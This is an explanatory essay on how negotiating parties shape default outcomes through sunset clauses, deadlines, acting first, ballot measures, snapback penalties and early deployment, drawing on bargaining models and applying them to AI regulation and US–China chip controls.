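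In Dziuda and Loeper's example, fiscal conservatives may want more public spending in a recession but refuse to vote for it, because they expect liberals to block cuts when the economy recovers. In the model, two parties repeatedly choose between two policies while events change what each party wants. Each party votes for the policy it wants as the future default more often than its current preferences justify. The parties therefore disagree more often, which makes the default matter more and gives both a reason to vote even more stubbornly.

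In one calculation, both parties prefer the same policy on average, though one of them only barely. Their votes conflict in 77% of periods, although their preferences conflict in 34%. The version published five years later, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016), showed that sufficiently patient parties can reach complete gridlock even if their preferences are almost identical.

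The problem disappears if one voter's support is always enough to change the policy in either direction, because that voter can reverse any choice later. Making a rule harder to repeal can therefore backfire. Dziuda and Loeper compare simple majority voting among three people with a procedure that lets a majority adopt a policy but requires unanimity to abandon it. In their example, the policy's opponents foresee that under the second procedure they could never get rid of it, so the alternative is in force 99.96% of the time in the long run, compared with 69% under simple majority. Campaigners may find it much harder to pass a law on AI that only a supermajority can weaken.

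Permanent deals can also help the parties agree. *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2012) models two parties that divide a budget between a public good and private benefits for themselves. Each year one party proposes a budget, and the other can reject it. If the default for the public good is zero every year, the party in power spends too little on it. The party has a reason to spend more if the default is last year's amount, because that amount will protect it after it loses power. In the model, both parties can be better off under the second default if they are patient, power changes hands often and they value the public good to a similar degree.

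Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, reaches another fairly hopeful result. Two players repeatedly divide a fixed sum. Each can pay a small cost to commit to a demand, and if the demands clash, they lose that round's money. If neither commits, they repeat the last division. When past deals don't affect the default, nobody ever commits to less than the whole sum. When past deals do affect it, patient players can settle into demanding half each in almost every round, though the model also allows worse outcomes.

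### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) applies a related idea to treaties. Governments first have to agree on one of several possible deals and then keep each other from cheating. Caring about the future discourages cheating, but it also makes agreement harder, because governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when a treaty will last.

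In Fearon's simplest model, two governments each wait for the other to accept the worse of two deals. Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, and having no deal leaves each government 5 a year worse off than the worse deal would. If they value next year's benefits 10% less than this year's, they agree within a year 63% of the time, even in the slowest version of the model. In that version, they agree within a year only 39% of the time if they value next year's benefits 5% less.

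Fearon contrasts border disputes, which governments expect to settle permanently and often leave unresolved for decades, with short-term matters such as intervening in currency markets, on which they agree quickly. Fearon admits the comparison is rough, because nobody can measure how patient a government is. Border disputes also differ from currency interventions in many other ways. Still, the argument suggests that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on a one-year limit on AI training than on a permanent one, though the one-year limit would also be easier to abandon.

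### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a deal temporary, which removes much of the reason to refuse it. Dziuda and Loeper favour automatic sunsets, which apply to every new law of a certain kind. Legislators don't have to worry about being stuck with today's choice, so they can vote for what they want now. Dziuda and Loeper note that 24 American states have sunset laws that end certain agencies unless legislators renew them.

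An expiry date also shifts power to people who want change. In 2015 the part of the Patriot Act that the US government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk was about to expire. The Senate's Republican leader wanted to renew it unchanged, but critics could block that by withholding their votes. The provision lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress passed a law that restored it but ended the bulk collection. If the provision had been permanent, the critics would have needed to get a new law past that leader.

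The weakness of a sunset clause is that a rule can lapse even when most people want to keep it. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault" weapons for ten years. Polls showed majority support for renewing the ban in 2004, and President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, but Congress never passed one. A sunset clause in an AI safety law would likewise let a minority that could not repeal the law end it by blocking renewal. Each renewal would also give lobbyists another chance to weaken the law, and companies would invest less in complying with a law they expected to disappear. Sunsets also remove the protection that Bowen and colleagues describe, since a party that loses power can no longer rely on what it agreed to earlier.

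Sometimes nobody believes a temporary measure will expire on schedule. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were set to expire, but Congress extended them in 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013. In the emergency limit example, the industry's allies should refuse even the one-year version if they think there is more than a one-third chance that public pressure will force them to renew it.

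Dziuda and Loeper also warn that a fixed default may be wrong if conditions swing back and forth. They suggest tying the default to conditions, as Sweden does by linking pensions to life expectancy. An AI law could similarly tighten its reporting duties automatically when models show dangerous skills in agreed tests.

### Start dates and deadlines

A start date puts pressure on whoever would be worse off when it arrives, and it works best when the negotiators can't move it. Fearon gives the example of the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which dragged on until May 1967, when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to run out. The administration hadn't asked for an extension, and the key concessions came at the last moment. In the later Uruguay Round, Congress did extend the deadline, and the United States and the European Community let dates pass while each waited for the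 other to concede on farm subsidies. The EU's high-risk deadline had the same weakness because the institutions that faced it could also postpone it.

Governments can also use an expiry date as a threat. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lasts until 2036, and the three countries could extend it at a joint review in July 2026. In June, President Trump said he was "not looking to renew" it (Herman, 2026, *North American free trade is gone, dead and buried*). Some people saw this as a way to press the other two countries for concessions, while Herman thought it ended any hope for the agreement. Either way, the threat can backfire, because companies that fear the agreement will lapse may build their factories elsewhere, leaving less to bargain over.

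### Acting first

A group of countries can sometimes change the default for everyone else by cooperating without them. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, calls this go-it-alone power. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 5 when nobody cooperates. Two others then form a club that draws trade away from it, leaving it with 2 if it stays out and 3 if it joins. It joins voluntarily, although it preferred the world before the club existed. A country's decision to sign an agreement therefore doesn't prove that the agreement made it better off.

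Gruber's main case in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009) is European monetary cooperation, whose architects could remove the old arrangement as an option. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Rosecrance praises Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions but disputes the explanation of why they have become stronger and more numerous.

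In a more recent example, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, including AI chips, and the machines that make them in October 2022. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines, and their governments could have let them keep selling. But many of these machines contain American parts, so the United States could have extended its own rules to them. Both governments adopted similar controls in 2023. American pressure was probably only part of the reason, since they may also have shared American worries about China.

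Acting first can provoke retaliation. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in 2023, and announced much wider controls on rare earths in October 2025. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend one of its newer export rules as part of a truce. Countries under pressure can also find other partners. During the talks to replace the North American Free Trade Agreement, Quartz reported that a new Pacific trade deal helped Mexico and Canada resist American demands by giving them other customers.

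### Executive orders, lawsuits and conditional money

A president can change the default without Congress, but the next president can change it back, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order on safety tests. Executive Order 14365 was meant to get around this by pressuring states to change their own laws. If a state weakens a law under that pressure, the law stays weak even after the order is revoked, unless the state changes it again.

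The national drinking age is the model for using money in this way. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold 5% of federal highway funds, and later 10%, from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because the penalty was small. In 2012 it ruled that Congress couldn't threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the programme. So a threat has to be large enough to influence states without being so large that courts strike it down. A president has even less legal room to attach conditions that Congress never approved.

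A lawsuit can change the default as soon as negotiators take it seriously, as in Colorado, but a plaintiff who loses can end up worse off. When pork producers lost their Supreme Court challenge to California's law in 2023, every state gained a ruling it could cite when regulating goods from elsewhere.

### Ballot measures and campaign money

In about half of American states, citizens can put a proposed law to voters without the approval of the legislature or governor. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted chatbots for children. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about technology, had backed the bill and proposed a ballot measure on the same subject for November 2026. OpenAI then proposed a narrower measure.

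Competing ballot measures would have been expensive for both OpenAI and Common Sense. If California voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so each campaign would have had to attack the other. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into one, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages and undergo independent safety audits. OpenAI promised $10 million for the campaign. Some advocates thought Common Sense had conceded too much. But without a deal, Common Sense would have had to fight a much richer opponent, and OpenAI would have risked a stricter law that it had no part in writing.

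A ballot measure can change the law without reaching voters, because California lets sponsors withdraw it until it officially qualifies for the ballot. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart collected more than 600,000 signatures for a privacy measure and offered to drop it if the legislature passed a privacy law. Lawmakers passed one on the last day he could withdraw the measure. They preferred their own law partly because California's legislature normally can't amend a voter-approved law without going back to the voters. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies used this limit to protect their exemption from a new employment law. They spent about $200 million on a measure that created the exemption and required seven eighths of each chamber to approve any amendment.

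Campaign spending changes the default more slowly, by affecting who will hold a veto and what politicians fear. In August 2025, AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, set up a group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Bores used the attacks to raise money and attract attention. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Some of the two sides' spending may therefore cancel out, as it can with lobbying.

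Influence can also work without visible spending. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) models an industry that wants no regulation, an agency that wants some, and a Congress that sets a starting rule and how far the agency may depart from it. The industry can offer contributions to Congress and later put pressure on the agency. If the law doesn't constrain the agency, the final rule is less strict than the agency wants, by an amount that increases with the harm the pressure does to the agency and decreases with its cost to the industry. On a scale where 0 is no regulation, if the agency wants 6 and that amount is 2, the result is 4. If the amount is 6 or more, the agency proposes no regulation and the industry doesn't need to lobby it.

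### Penalties written in advance

Some agreements set their own default for what happens if a party breaks them. The best-known example is the snapback in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Restoring them would normally have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under the snapback, if a member of the deal reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote, so Russia and China could no longer block the sanctions' return.

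The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members said it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned a month later, as the deal provided. Iran, Russia and China called their return invalid, and Iran abandoned an arrangement on inspections that it had just reached, leaving inspectors with less access.

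Negotiators could use this design in an AI agreement. For example, the United States might loosen chip controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. The controls would return automatically after a reported violation unless every party voted to waive them. But restoring the controls wouldn't bring back chips already delivered, just as sanctions couldn't erase what Iran had learned about enriching uranium. China might also refuse a clause that lets the United States decide when a violation has occurred.

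### Deploying before rules exist

A company can also release a product while the law is unclear and let its users defend it. The company earns money while legislators argue, and any later restriction takes something away from people who already have it. Uber entered many cities this way. When Austin, Texas, required drivers to give fingerprints, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning to remove the rule in a local vote. They lost in May 2016 and left the city. A year later the Texas legislature replaced local rules with a state law that didn't require fingerprints, and both companies came back.

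Early release has had mixed results for AI companies. ChatGPT gained millions of users within weeks of its release in November 2022, which made banning it unattractive. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked access there, then restored it a month later after adding privacy notices and an age check. But ChatGPT's success also helped persuade the European Parliament to push for the AI Act's duties on the models behind such products. Publishing a model's weights is a stronger form of early release, because no later rule can recall them.

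### Plan or accident

Actors may rarely plan this way. Oregon's school boards didn't choose a default based on the tax base of 1916, and the lawmakers who set the AI Act's start dates were mainly trying to give companies time to prepare. But defaults can shape a deal even when nobody intended them to. The models also assume that people look several steps ahead, which busy legislators may not do.

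In *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*, Duffy and Kim (2023) tested whether people raise the default to protect themselves later. They had 150 students play the game that Bowen and colleagues describe. Each round, pairs divided 100 points between a shared account and two private ones, and one player valued the shared account more than the other did. In theory, when proposing, that player should put 40 points in the shared account if its default resets every round. If the last agreed amount becomes the default, that player should put in about 65, to protect themselves after they lose the right to propose.

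Proposers put an average of 47 points into the shared account when the default reset and 57 when it carried over. This difference could arise without planning, because after a few rounds a higher default lets the other player demand more. The first round is a better test, since the default was then the same under both rules. In that round, players who valued the shared account more put more into it when the default would carry over, though with only five sessions for each rule the result is borderline (p = 0.059). The others showed no clear difference, as the theory predicts. The students also gave their partners many more private points than the theory implies, apparently out of fairness.

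Outside a laboratory, the best evidence that someone made a move to gain bargaining power is an offer to undo it in return for a deal. Mactaggart made such an offer, so there is little doubt about the purpose of the signatures. Other evidence is that someone rejects a deal they admit they would like today, or pays for a move that makes sense only as a threat. Internal documents would settle many cases. New York's RAISE Act is harder to judge, because a governor who simply wanted safer AI would also have signed it. If New York offered to drop its law in return for a strong federal one, that would suggest that the law was partly a bargaining tool.

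A lack of visible action proves little about whether actors influence the default. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an industry whose threat is strong enough never has to carry it out. Dziuda and Loeper similarly warn that the rarity of automatic sunsets doesn't count against their theory, because each side may prefer a permanent default that favours it, even though legislators as a group might gain from sunsets.
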